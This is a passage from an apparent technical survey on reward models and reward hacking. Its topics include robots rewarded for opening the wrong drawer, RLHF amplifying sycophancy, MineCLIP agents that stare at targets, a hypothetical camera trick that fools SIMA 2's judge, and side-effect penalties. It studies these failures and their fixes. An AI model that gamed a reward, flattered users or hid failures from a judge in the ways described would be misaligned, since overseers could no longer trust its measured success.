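| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 19.9% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.8% | 64.0% |

Successes have the highest mean score, but wrong-object failures grow almost as fast because both replace the same low-scoring failures.

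Training limited the size of each update instead of applying this exact penalty, so the formula is an approximation. Luo and colleagues tested it by reweighting the starting policy's recorded rollouts until the mean reward had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The actual increases, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For another reward, a success classifier trained on simulator labels, the same method predicted a gain of about 33 points in success, but the actual gain was 16. Reweighting only changes how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas training can create new behaviour and may stop well short of the optimum.

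Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In a restricted version of the drawer experiment, training left the policy unchanged and could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to it. In one run against Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 and successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that anyone measuring success would have noticed.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. For roughly 30–40% of their test prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that corrected the user. They generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favoured it, and less common on the others.

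### Predicting what happens in a stacking task

Luo and colleagues' second task was to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked the decoy half the time, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. Because it picked up only one cube, stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the target. The relevant question is therefore whether decoy stacks score higher than target stacks, not whether they score above the overall mean.

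Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube was there. With a near-red decoy in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so wrong-object stacks were predicted to increase. With the cubes swapped, target stacks averaged 0.73 and decoy stacks about 0.52, so no increase was predicted. A third test put the target back in the first position but used a blue decoy in half the rollouts. Stacks of the blue decoy from the second position averaged only 0.17. Because the policy chose the same position for both decoy colours, the combined scores favoured the target.

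| Position of target, colour of decoy | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second, near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First, near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

The researchers made these predictions before training, and trained with Robometer at least three times in each placement. Training on the simulator's success signal eliminated wrong-object stacks even in the first placement, which again suggests that the reward caused them.

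The stacking test also shows that applying the rule requires judging which outcomes replace which. In the second placement, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and all rollouts 0.34. Comparing these averages, as in the drawer task, would have led to the wrong prediction.

### Accuracy depends on which policy the test uses

Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Fluri, Lang and colleagues that low prediction error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. Regret is the gap in true return between the best possible policy and the trained one. Suppose a reward model correctly scores 999 of 1,000 recorded rollouts, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, but gives 1.01 to the remaining one, in which the arm opens the wrong drawer. Its average error is only about 0.001 because the policy that made the recordings rarely opened that drawer. A policy that fully maximises the score,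 however, will open the wrong drawer every time.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training a language model is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything the initial policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks all outputs perfectly. A less accurate reward model can raise the true reward faster if its scores for those outputs are further apart. Different policies are likely to produce different outputs, so the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another.

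A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark can still produce a slightly worse language model. In one comparison in *RewardBench 2* (2025), training with a reward model that scored 68.5 on the benchmark produced a language model that scored 59.8, while training with one that scored 55.5 produced a language model that scored 60.7. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on this benchmark predicted the outcome of training much less well than accuracy on examples from the training data did.

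*The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) tests reward models on 250 recorded rollouts from two robot policies, because running reinforcement learning for every version of a reward model would be impractical. A test like this doesn't include the policy that the engineer is about to train.

### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turn their rule into a check that uses the right policy and doesn't require a training run:

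1. Run the initial policy on a set of test situations.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the rollouts they can replace.

The check took 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It also flagged the other rewards in the drawer experiment. RoboReward's mean score was 0.95 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 overall, and the published recipe's rescaled return averaged 0.70 for wrong-object failures and 0.63 overall. On a physical robot, a person can label the rollouts from video. In the 120 physical trials of the starting policy, Robometer's mean score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall, so the check would have rejected Robometer there too.

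Its predictions were correct in all nine sets of training runs where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of the nine before training. But these sets cover only two tasks, and most used some form of Robometer, so they aren't nine independent tests.

The check also requires someone to think of the failure in advance. A person who labels rollouts only as successes or failures would see the reassuring AUROC of 0.850. If the initial policy never opens the wrong drawer, there are no such rollouts to score, though the policy might still learn to open it during training.

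### Why gentler training only slows the effect

A natural response to a flawed reward is to train on it less, by stopping early or raising the KL penalty. In the formula for weak optimisation, a larger $\beta$ shrinks every change but reverses none. With the drawer scores, each percentage point of extra success comes with about 0.74 points of extra wrong-object failures, whatever $\beta$ is.

Measurements during training show the same pattern. For the second starting policy, Luo and colleagues recorded the average changes at four points:

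| Training iterations | Success (percentage points) | Wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Policies trained on the success classifier moved slightly further from this starting policy, but their wrong-object failures didn't increase. So the distance a policy moves doesn't explain the problem.

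More training might eventually help in the first drawer experiment, but only slowly. If the mean score for each outcome stayed the same, wrong-object failures would start to decline only once the overall mean rose above their mean of 0.61, which would require at least 14 successes for every failure of another kind. Wrong-object failures started 0.29 above the overall mean but could never fall more than 0.03 below it, so the pressure to remove them would be at most about a tenth of the initial pressure that made them more common. For the second starting policy, wrong-object failures averaged 0.70 and successes 0.63, so strong optimisation could make matters worse.

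Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe another way a KL penalty can fail. If a reward model occasionally makes enormous overestimates, a policy can get a very high average reward by producing those cases slightly more often, with almost no penalty and no real improvement in its behaviour. That can't happen with Robometer, whose scores never exceed 1. They also prove that, under some technical conditions, the penalty can lead to good outcomes when large errors are rare enough and independent of the true value. The drawer task doesn't meet the independence condition, because the overestimates are concentrated in failures.

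### Putting the other objects back

Changing the reward works better. Luo and colleagues remove the credit a rollout earns for moving an object the instruction doesn't name. After each rollout, the system restores the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames. It puts the upper and lower drawers back where they started, leaves the robot and the middle drawer as saved, and re-renders the images. Robometer then scores the new images with the original instruction. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, these images show the robot beside an unchanged cabinet.

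With these images, the mean score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. The check therefore predicted no increase in wrong-object failures, and the results of three training runs were close to this prediction. Wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points and success by 14.1, similar to the results with the simulator's own measurement. In the stacking placement where Robometer had raised wrong-object stacks to 69%, the repaired reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained in simulation with the repaired reward succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies, but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials rather than 24.2%.

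Rendering the images again without moving the objects back didn't help. In the stacking task, the three runs with this control ended with 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks in 128 rollouts. Two of them ended with one success each, down from 24, so a check on the success rate would have caught this failure.

A simpler rule, which gives no reward if any unnamed object moves more than 1 mm, failed for another reason. The starting policy succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts, but in 85 of those it also nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm, so the rule would give them no reward. Training with the rule reduced successes to 25 out of 512.

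The repair needs a simulator because it uses the exact position of every object at every scored frame and has to show a scene that never existed. A camera on a physical robot records only what happened. Software could perhaps edit the unwanted movement out of the video, but any editing mistakes would add further error to the reward.

For a task like the drawer, a designer with such a simulator could simply measure the drawer's position. The repair is more useful when the simulator tracks every object's position but nobody has written a success test. It still needs a list of the objects named in the instruction, and it keeps everything else from affecting the reward. If the robot knocks over a mug on its way to the drawer, the system puts the mug back before Robometer receives the images.

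### How far two tasks support a general claim

The drawer experiment shows that an accurate reward model and a rising success rate don't guarantee good behaviour. The result held across two reward models, two starting policies and repeated runs, and the reweighting formula gives a reason to expect the same thing elsewhere. This evidence can't show how often it happens in practice, because the main experiments used between one and eight training runs per reward, on policies built for a single task.

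The set-ups also made wrong-object failures fairly likely. The upper drawer was already partly open, the stacking demonstrations included the decoy, and the starting policies acted on the wrong object in 14% to 20% of rollouts. The formula multiplies the starting share of these failures, so with the drawer scores and $\beta = 2$, a policy that opened the wrong drawer in 1% of rollouts before training would do so in about 1.1% afterwards.

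Even under these favourable conditions, wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of the 20 training runs in the restricted experiments with fixed noise inputs. There was a clear increase in all five drawer runs with Robometer, but in none of the six with LIV, an older reward model that compares the final image with the instruction.

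## What replaces a success test in an open-ended world?

Luo and colleagues could count how often the robot opened the wrong drawer because the simulator measured the position of every drawer. Many tasks in open-ended environments have no such measurement. For example, the MineRL BASALT contest, held in 2021 and 2022, asked Minecraft-playing agents to "build a new house in the style of the village". In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) picked tasks like this because they expected reward functions for them to be hard to write.

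### Why no program can check the house

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) gives the full instructions for the house-building task. The agent starts in or near a village of any type, with a stock of building materials and a limit of 12 minutes. It must build the house in an appropriate place, such as beside the path, without harming the village. It must then turn around slowly, so that all the walls and the roof come into view, and end the attempt.

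Parts of a test for the new house are easy to program. Minecraft stores the type of every block, so a program could check that the house has a door and that its walls and roof enclose a space. Style is harder to check. A rule that the house must use the same materials as its neighbours would accept a plain cube of oak planks, and a policy trained on that rule would probably learn to build the cube, because it needs few blocks. A rule that the house must match an existing one would reject the kind of house the organisers most wanted, one that differs slightly from the others but keeps their style.

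The ban on harm has a similar problem. A program can't reject every change to the landscape, because the agent may have to level the ground before it builds. The instructions give only examples of harm: damaging houses or farms, attacking villagers and taking animals from existing pens.

Other tasks lack a test only because running one would take too much computation. Finding an ocean is a clear enough goal, but *MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that the simulator doesn't record where the oceans are in a randomly generated world, and that searching the whole world block by block would be impractical. The paper's Minecraft benchmark has 1,581 tasks that a program can check and 1,560 "creative" tasks without a straightforward test.

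Minecraft also provides few hints about what the designer wants. In many Atari games, an agent that does the wrong thing soon dies or gets stuck, so even an agent rewarded only for curiosity can reach a high score. Shah and colleagues chose Minecraft because people pursue many different goals in it.

### Human judges

A person who has read the instructions can watch a video of the house and judge whether it fits the village. Shah and colleagues call human evaluation an "unavoidable evil" because any other measure would probably need the formal specification that these tasks lack.

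The other three BASALT tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, and build a pen beside a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it. The picture was whatever the agent saw when it ended the attempt. The organisers supplied recordings of people doing each task but no reward, and let teams use almost any method.

To score the entries, the organisers recorded the agents in the same set of test worlds. A judge watched videos of two agents in the same world and decided which had done the task better, or called a draw. TrueSkill, a rating system for games, turned these decisions into a rating $x$ for each agent on each task. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings for a task, the agent's score on it is

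$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

The 1 in the denominator prevents tiny differences from deciding the contest when all the agents perform about equally on a task.

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that 65 judges spent 273 hours making 3,049 usable comparisons in 2022, more than five minutes on each. Two of the organisers, both expert players, also did the tasks.

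| Player | House | Average over the four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human player 2 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human player 1 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third place) | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.16 | −1.35 |

These scores only rank the players against one another. GoUp's 1.11 means that judges tended to prefer its houses to those of the other teams, which could be true even if none of the houses was any good. The human players provide a reference point, and GoUp scored well below them.

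The 2021 leaderboard had no human players. All ten teams and the baseline had house scores between −0.12 and 0.18. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) puts the typical uncertainty of one rating at about 0.7, so the judges found no clear difference between the houses. That year, 80% of comparisons ended in a draw. In 2022, 28% to 44% did, depending on the task, but the organisers had also changed how they recruited judges.

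### What the leading entries learned from people

GoUp mostly scripted its house-building, with fixed sequences of actions for putting up pillars, walls and doors, and image processing to keep the agent facing the right way. The learned parts moved the agent and recognised things such as caves, animals and flat ground. KAIROS, the winner in 2021, combined a learned navigation policy with hand-written routines, and used a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images to help decide which routine to run. In both years, the second-placed team relied on imitating the human recordings.

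Rewards learned from preferences contributed little. NotYourRL, which came third in 2021, trained a reward model that picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. Training on its scores didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted a version trained by imitation alone. To save time, the team had generated the preferences with a rule instead of asking people. The rule ranked human clips above agent clips, agent clips above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. A model could get many of these comparisons right by recognising human play, without learning what makes a good house.

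In 2022, the teams KAIROS and KABasalt built their systems around learning a reward from preferences. Both won research prizes, but their average scores of −0.36 and −0.38 were slightly below the baseline's.

The small amount of feedback may be part of the reason. When the organisers retrained the finalists' agents, they allowed at most ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks. At the pace of the final judging, ten hours would allow about 110 comparisons. The final judges also had to explain each choice and answer several other questions, so a team could have collected more comparisons by asking simpler questions about shorter clips.

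Those further questions exposed differences that a yes-or-no test would miss. Milani and colleagues found that GoUp's agent made waterfalls about as often as the human players, but was much worse at choosing a good location and taking a good picture.

Human judges make errors too. A judge sees only the video, which is presumably why the house task requires a tour of the walls and roof. Shah and colleagues also warn that judges may give too much weight to features that don't matter. They don't consider this a major problem for a contest, where teams should aim to satisfy the judges, but it would matter more if someone were going to use what the agent built.

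### Matching video to words

People are too slow to reward an agent at every step, so Fan and colleagues trained a model called MineCLIP to do it. Many Minecraft players post videos in which they talk about what they are doing. Fan and colleagues took 640,000 short clips from a collection of more than 730,000 such videos and paired each clip with the words spoken around that time. The model learned to score a clip higher with its own words than with words from other clips, much as Liu and colleagues' critic learned to tell true pairs from false ones. The method therefore relies on players' words matching what is on the screen.

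During reinforcement learning, MineCLIP receives the agent's last 16 camera frames and $N$ sentences. One sentence describes the goal, such as "shear a sheep", and the others describe alternatives, such as "milk a cow" or "hunt a sheep". The model outputs the probability $P$ that the frames match the goal sentence and not one of the others. The reward is

$$r = \max\left(P - \frac{1}{N},\; 0\right)$$

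so a probability no better than guessing earns nothing.

This formula worked well for animals and monsters, which keep moving. When the target stood still, the agent could learn to stare at it without going any closer. Suppose there are four sentences, and $P$ is 0.8 whenever the agent looks at a Nether portal, a gateway to another part of the game. Standing still and looking at the portal earns 0.55 per step, or 110 over 200 steps. For these tasks, Fan and colleagues rewarded the change in probability instead:

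$$r_t = P_t - P_{t-1}$$

With this version, as with potential-based shaping, an agent earns nothing more by continuing to stare. But agents milked a cow in only 8% of attempts, compared with 65% under the first formula, and never managed to hunt one. The designer still has to choose a formula that suits the task.

Fan and colleagues compared MineCLIP with rewards written by hand on eight tasks that the game can check. The hand-written rewards used information that MineCLIP didn't have. In the cow-milking task, for example, the agent received a reward each time it got closer to the cow than before and a large bonus for getting the milk. A third set of agents received a reward only for success.

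| Task | MineCLIP | Hand-written reward | Success reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

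The averages are 37% for MineCLIP and 45% for the hand-written rewards. Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these first two columns ($p = 0.40$) and conclude that the two kinds of reward are comparable. That conclusion is a bit generous, because a test on eight tasks with such uneven results could detect only a large difference. The low scores with sheep, though, may be due more to unstable training than to the reward. An agent that later learned all the tasks by imitating successful attempts from earlier training sheared the sheep 74% of the time.

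The MineCLIP agents also received the game's true success signal on these eight tasks. MineCLIP therefore replaced the hand-written progress reward but not the success test.

MineCLIP replaced the success test on four creative tasks, where it was the agent's only reward and also determined whether the agent had succeeded. By this measure, agents found a portal in 37% of attempts and an ocean in 33%, dug a hole in 92% and laid carpet in 98%. To check the measure, people collected 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each task. Fan and colleagues report agreement as an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded with the share of successes that were accepted. Accepting every attempt would score 67, and MineCLIP scored between 97 and 100.

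Fan and colleagues tested more complicated tasks on YouTube clips and found lower agreement. MineCLIP scored 96 for riding a minecart, 79 for building a farm and 64 for building a house. If the house test had as many failures as successes, accepting every clip would have scored slightly more than 64. The village house would be harder to judge because it has to be compared with its neighbours. Also, 16 frames can't show much of an attempt that lasts up to 14,400 steps.

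MineCLIP's score also depends on how the camera moves. During training, agents jerked the camera around in a way human players rarely do, which made the reward much less reliable. Fan and colleagues therefore penalised abrupt changes in the agent's choice of actions.

### Worlds where every goal has a test

A designer who controls the world can avoid the problem by allowing only goals that a program can check. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) does this with XLand, a family of simulated 3D worlds in which up to three players move among cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs.

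Every XLand goal combines predicates about a few physical relations, including being near something, being on it, seeing it and holding it. A goal consists of one or more options, each of which is a list of predicates that must all be true. For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when predicate $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$, and 0 otherwise, the reward is

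$$r(s) = \max_i \, \min_j \, \phi_{ij}(s)$$

An option's minimum is 1 only if all its predicates are true, and the maximum across options is 1 if at least one option is satisfied. The player receives this reward at each of the 900 steps in a rollout, so it does best by reaching the goal early and staying there. Hide and seek needs one predicate per player, because the seeker's goal is to see the hider and the hider's goal is not to be seen.

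The trained agent earned some reward on every test task that people could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it hadn't trained on. Satisfying the goal for a single step is enough to earn some reward, so the agent may have done some of these tasks poorly.

XLand has a vast number of goals, but its designers chose in advance all the relations that make up those goals, and none of them describes the style of a building. Because the reward depends only on the current state, a goal can't require the player to pick up the sphere before the cube, unless the objects' current positions show the order.

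### Tests that a language model writes

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, remove the fixed list of relations by having a language model write each new task as a program. Their system repeats the following steps:

1. A language model reads descriptions of several earlier tasks, some learned and some failed, and proposes a new one in words.
2. A language model writes code for the simulated world, the reward and the rule for ending a rollout.
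3. Another model compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly different.
4. An agent trains on the task by reinforcement learning, and a success detector determines whether it has learned it.

In one example, a robot crosses a bridge with moving segments. The code builds the bridge, puts the robot at one end, moves the segments, rewards progress across and ends the rollout if the robot falls off. Because the same program creates the world and the reward, the reward can use the exact position of every object. The model can also keep the world and change only the reward. In a world with a ball and a moving target, it can reward the robot for hitting the target in one task and penalise any contact in the next.

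This approach relies on the language model to translate the words into code correctly. If the code doesn't run, the system returns the error message to the model, which gets up to five attempts to fix it. But code that runs can still reward the wrong thing. Suppose the bridge reward, like the bicycle reward, counts every centimetre forwards and subtracts nothing for moving back. A robot could then stand on a segment that slides back and forth and collect reward without taking a step.

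Eureka, which also uses a language model to write rewards, would discard this one because a person has supplied a separate metric for the task. When a system keeps inventing tasks, a person can't supply a new metric for each one, so the success detector has to catch the error.

In principle, such a system could create almost any task that a computer can simulate, but Faldor and colleagues tested a version limited to one physics simulator, mainly using a robot with six possible actions. A language model could also write a test for the village house, but it would have to replace "style" with something a program can measure. If it chose the share of matching materials, the oak cube would pass again.

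### A general model as task setter and judge

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) introduces a game-playing agent from Google DeepMind that can practise without a programmed reward. The agent is a version of the company's Gemini model that watches the screen and controls the game with a keyboard and mouse. It was first trained on human play and on tasks with programmed checks in several games. In a new game, it improves with the help of two more Gemini models. The first suggests tasks that the agent can probably do from its current situation. The second scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

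The judge follows a written rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. The researchers adjusted the rubric so that its scores on a small set of attempts matched people's preferences between pairs of those attempts. They don't report how often the judge and people agree, so it is unclear whether the judge is more accurate than robot reward models such as RoboReward.

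The main test was in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent hadn't trained on. To measure improvement separately from the choice of tasks, the researchers first used a fixed set, with instructions such as "Gather the berries" and "Extinguish the campfire". At the start, the agent scored above 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for at least several hours.

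The researchers repeated the process in Genie 3, a world model that generates photorealistic scenes as the agent moves through them. The agent practised in urban scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. It hadn't practised in natural scenes, but its scores also rose on most test tasks there, such as walking to a red mushroom.

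### Testing with the judge that supplied the reward

In ASKA, the same Gemini judge provided the reward and scored the agent before and after practice, and this was apparently true in Genie 3 as well. Training can raise these scores by making the agent succeed more often or by teaching it to fail in ways the judge counts as success, and the same judge can't tell which happened.

For example, suppose an agent extinguishes the campfire in 10% of attempts, and in another 10% turns the camera so that the flames are out of view. If the judge accepts both, the measured success rate is 20%. Training might then replace the remaining failures with the camera trick, raising the measured rate to 100% while the true rate stays at 10%.

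There is no evidence that this happened in *SIMA 2*, but the scores can't rule it out. New test tasks don't solve the problem, because the judge may make the same mistakes on them. The results in Genie 3's natural scenes are therefore better evidence that the learned behaviour carries over to new places than that the scores are correct.

Another problem with the comparison to human players is that the agent had trained on the rubric and the players hadn't. A player who completes the task after wandering for a while may lose points for unnecessary actions, so a higher average score doesn't necessarily mean the agent succeeded more often.

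The other systems differ in how far their tests are independent of their training:

| Result | What the agents trained on | What measured success |
|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP, eight tasks | MineCLIP and the game's success signal | The game's success signal |
| MineCLIP, four creative tasks | MineCLIP | MineCLIP, which people had checked on 200 attempts per task |
| BASALT, leading entries | Mainly human recordings, plus scripts | Human judges |
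| XLand | Predicates | The same predicates |
| SIMA 2, fixed ASKA tasks | Gemini judge | The same judge |
| SIMA 2, ASKA technology tree | Gemini judge | Progress in the game |

Using the same test twice is reasonable in XLand because the predicates define the goal, but a Gemini score only estimates whether the agent has extinguished the fire. The check on MineCLIP is useful but incomplete, because the failures people collected may not include the ones that training on MineCLIP would make common.

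The best independent evidence for SIMA 2 comes from the technology tree in the game ASKA, the sequence of materials, tools and buildings that a player works through. The agent trained with the full system, including the task setter, which focused on skills needed to progress in the game and on those where the agent was weak. People then guided the trained agent through the tree with instructions. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 agent and its predecessor, and built a shelter within an hour. Whether a shelter gets built depends on the game's rules rather than on how convincing a video looks, so at least some of the improvement must be real.

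But people chose the instructions, so the test shows that the agent had become better at carrying them out and gives little evidence of whether it could plan the sequence alone. The test also came from a different training run from the one on the fixed tasks, so it can't confirm that the agent succeeded at all of those tasks or that it outperformed people.

*SIMA 2* uses more direct checks elsewhere. In ASKA, programs test for success by reading the text on the screen, and some require the text to stay visible for several seconds to avoid counting accidents. For tasks in other games that no program can easily check, five people rate each video, because individual raters don't always agree. Either method would have shown how much of the score increase on the fixed ASKA tasks was real. Only human ratings would work for the village house, because neither the game's rules nor its on-screen text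 indicates whether a building suits its surroundings.

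## What happens to everything the goal does not mention?

The village-house task in Minecraft prohibited harming the village, but the kitchen-table goal has no similar restriction. A state belongs to the goal set whenever the plate, mug, fork, cereal box and book are in their places, whatever has happened to the rest of the kitchen. A side effect is a change that the goal neither requires nor rules out.

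Suppose a glass vase stands on the counter between the table and the dish rack, and carrying the mug around it takes two more steps than moving straight through it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the route through the vase has about a 2% higher return. The reward has no penalty for breaking the vase, so training favours that route. If the vase stood at the other end of the counter, touching it would not increase the return.

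The designer could add a sixth predicate for the vase, but the window, the tap and the cat would each need one too. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) relates this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI. A complete description of an action has to list everything that stays the same as well as everything that changes.

### Omitted features and shared resources

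Indifference can also lead to steady damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot receives a proxy that rises with only some of the attributes, and it keeps improving this proxy as long as the constraint allows.

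Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the final state can't have maximized it.

The paper's example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose none can fall below zero and all start at 5, which gives the highest possible total, 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and zero of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's own run, which starts with high diversity and well-being, utility rises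 before it falls, so early results would look encouraging.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which final utility can end up arbitrarily low, whichever attributes the designer included and whatever algorithm the robot uses. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns typically produce this situation. Each further gain in revenue is worth less for the resources it uses, but the system keeps pursuing it.

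The kitchen table example doesn't fit these assumptions very well. The theorem's proxy keeps rising as whatever it includes increases, whereas a goal reward stops at 1 once the five objects are put away. The theorem also assumes that all attributes compete for the same resources, but a vase in the next room uses nothing the robot needs. For a goal that can be finished, incidental damage seems a more likely problem than a steady loss of everything the goal doesn't mention. The theorem better describes an open-ended reward, such as a reward for each order packed in a warehouse.

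Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the problem disappears if the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy is the person's utility with those values held fixed, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that keeping a large and unknown set of attributes constant is hard. The person can instead revise the proxy at regular intervals, but this is guaranteed to help only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

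### A score of zero for damage

Batra and colleagues argue that a useful robot has to understand which things to leave alone, so an agent shouldn't count as successful if it puts every target object in place but makes a mess of the rest of the scene. Their "do no harm" test is a single true-or-false predicate, and an agent that fails it gets a completion score of zero.

In the simplest version, every object outside the task must end up close to where it started. Under this rule, a robot that puts away all five objects but shoves the toaster across the counter scores the same as one that never moved. The designer can exempt objects whose movement doesn't matter. The test can also limit the forces on objects during the attempt, which would catch a robot that throws a bowl aside and later puts it back.

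The room-rearrangement challenge applies the idea in its strict score. Weihs and colleagues define $M_{\text{start}}$ as the set of objects out of place when the agent begins tidying, and $M_{\text{end}}$ as the set out of place when it stops. The score is 0 if $M_{\text{end}}$ contains any object that was not in $M_{\text{start}}$. Otherwise it is

$$1 - \frac{|M_{\text{end}}|}{|M_{\text{start}}|}$$

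An agent that fixes four of five objects scores 80%, but if it also knocks a lamp out of position, it scores 0. A broken object always counts as out of place. However, an object can pass the overlap test even if the agent has turned it to face the wall. The challenge's energy measure instead reflects how much damage the agent does.

Strictly speaking, this challenge has no side effects, because the goal of restoring the whole room covers every object. An instruction such as "open the middle drawer" doesn't cover the other drawers, and Luo and colleagues' test for success didn't check them either. Adding a "do no harm" test to the reward is also difficult. Luo and colleagues tried giving no reward when another object moved, but this mostly penalized successful attempts.

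### Relative reachability

A more flexible approach is to subtract a penalty for changing the world, without listing the changes to avoid. In the general form that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A penalty can allow some irreversible changes, which a strict ban can't. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for them. Saving two steps shouldn't outweigh the penalty for a vase.

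Their measure of deviation depends on what the agent could still do. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states $s$ in the world:

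$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s} \max\bigl(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\bigr)$$

If a robot moves among ten squares in a room with one vase, there are 20 states, ten with the vase intact and ten with it broken. With $\gamma_r = 1$, distance doesn't matter. The robot can reach all 20 states while the vase is intact, but only ten once it is broken. Breaking the vase therefore has a penalty of $10/20 = 0.5$, before multiplying by $\beta$.

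A simpler measure would penalise the agent only if it could no longer return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues object that this penalises one broken vase as heavily as a hundred. Relative reachability does distinguish them, but not by much. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so breaking $k$ vases has a penalty of $1 - 2^{-k}$. The first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, and the next nine together add about 0.499. A robot that has already broken several vases therefore faces almost no further penalty for breaking more. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, which could correct this.

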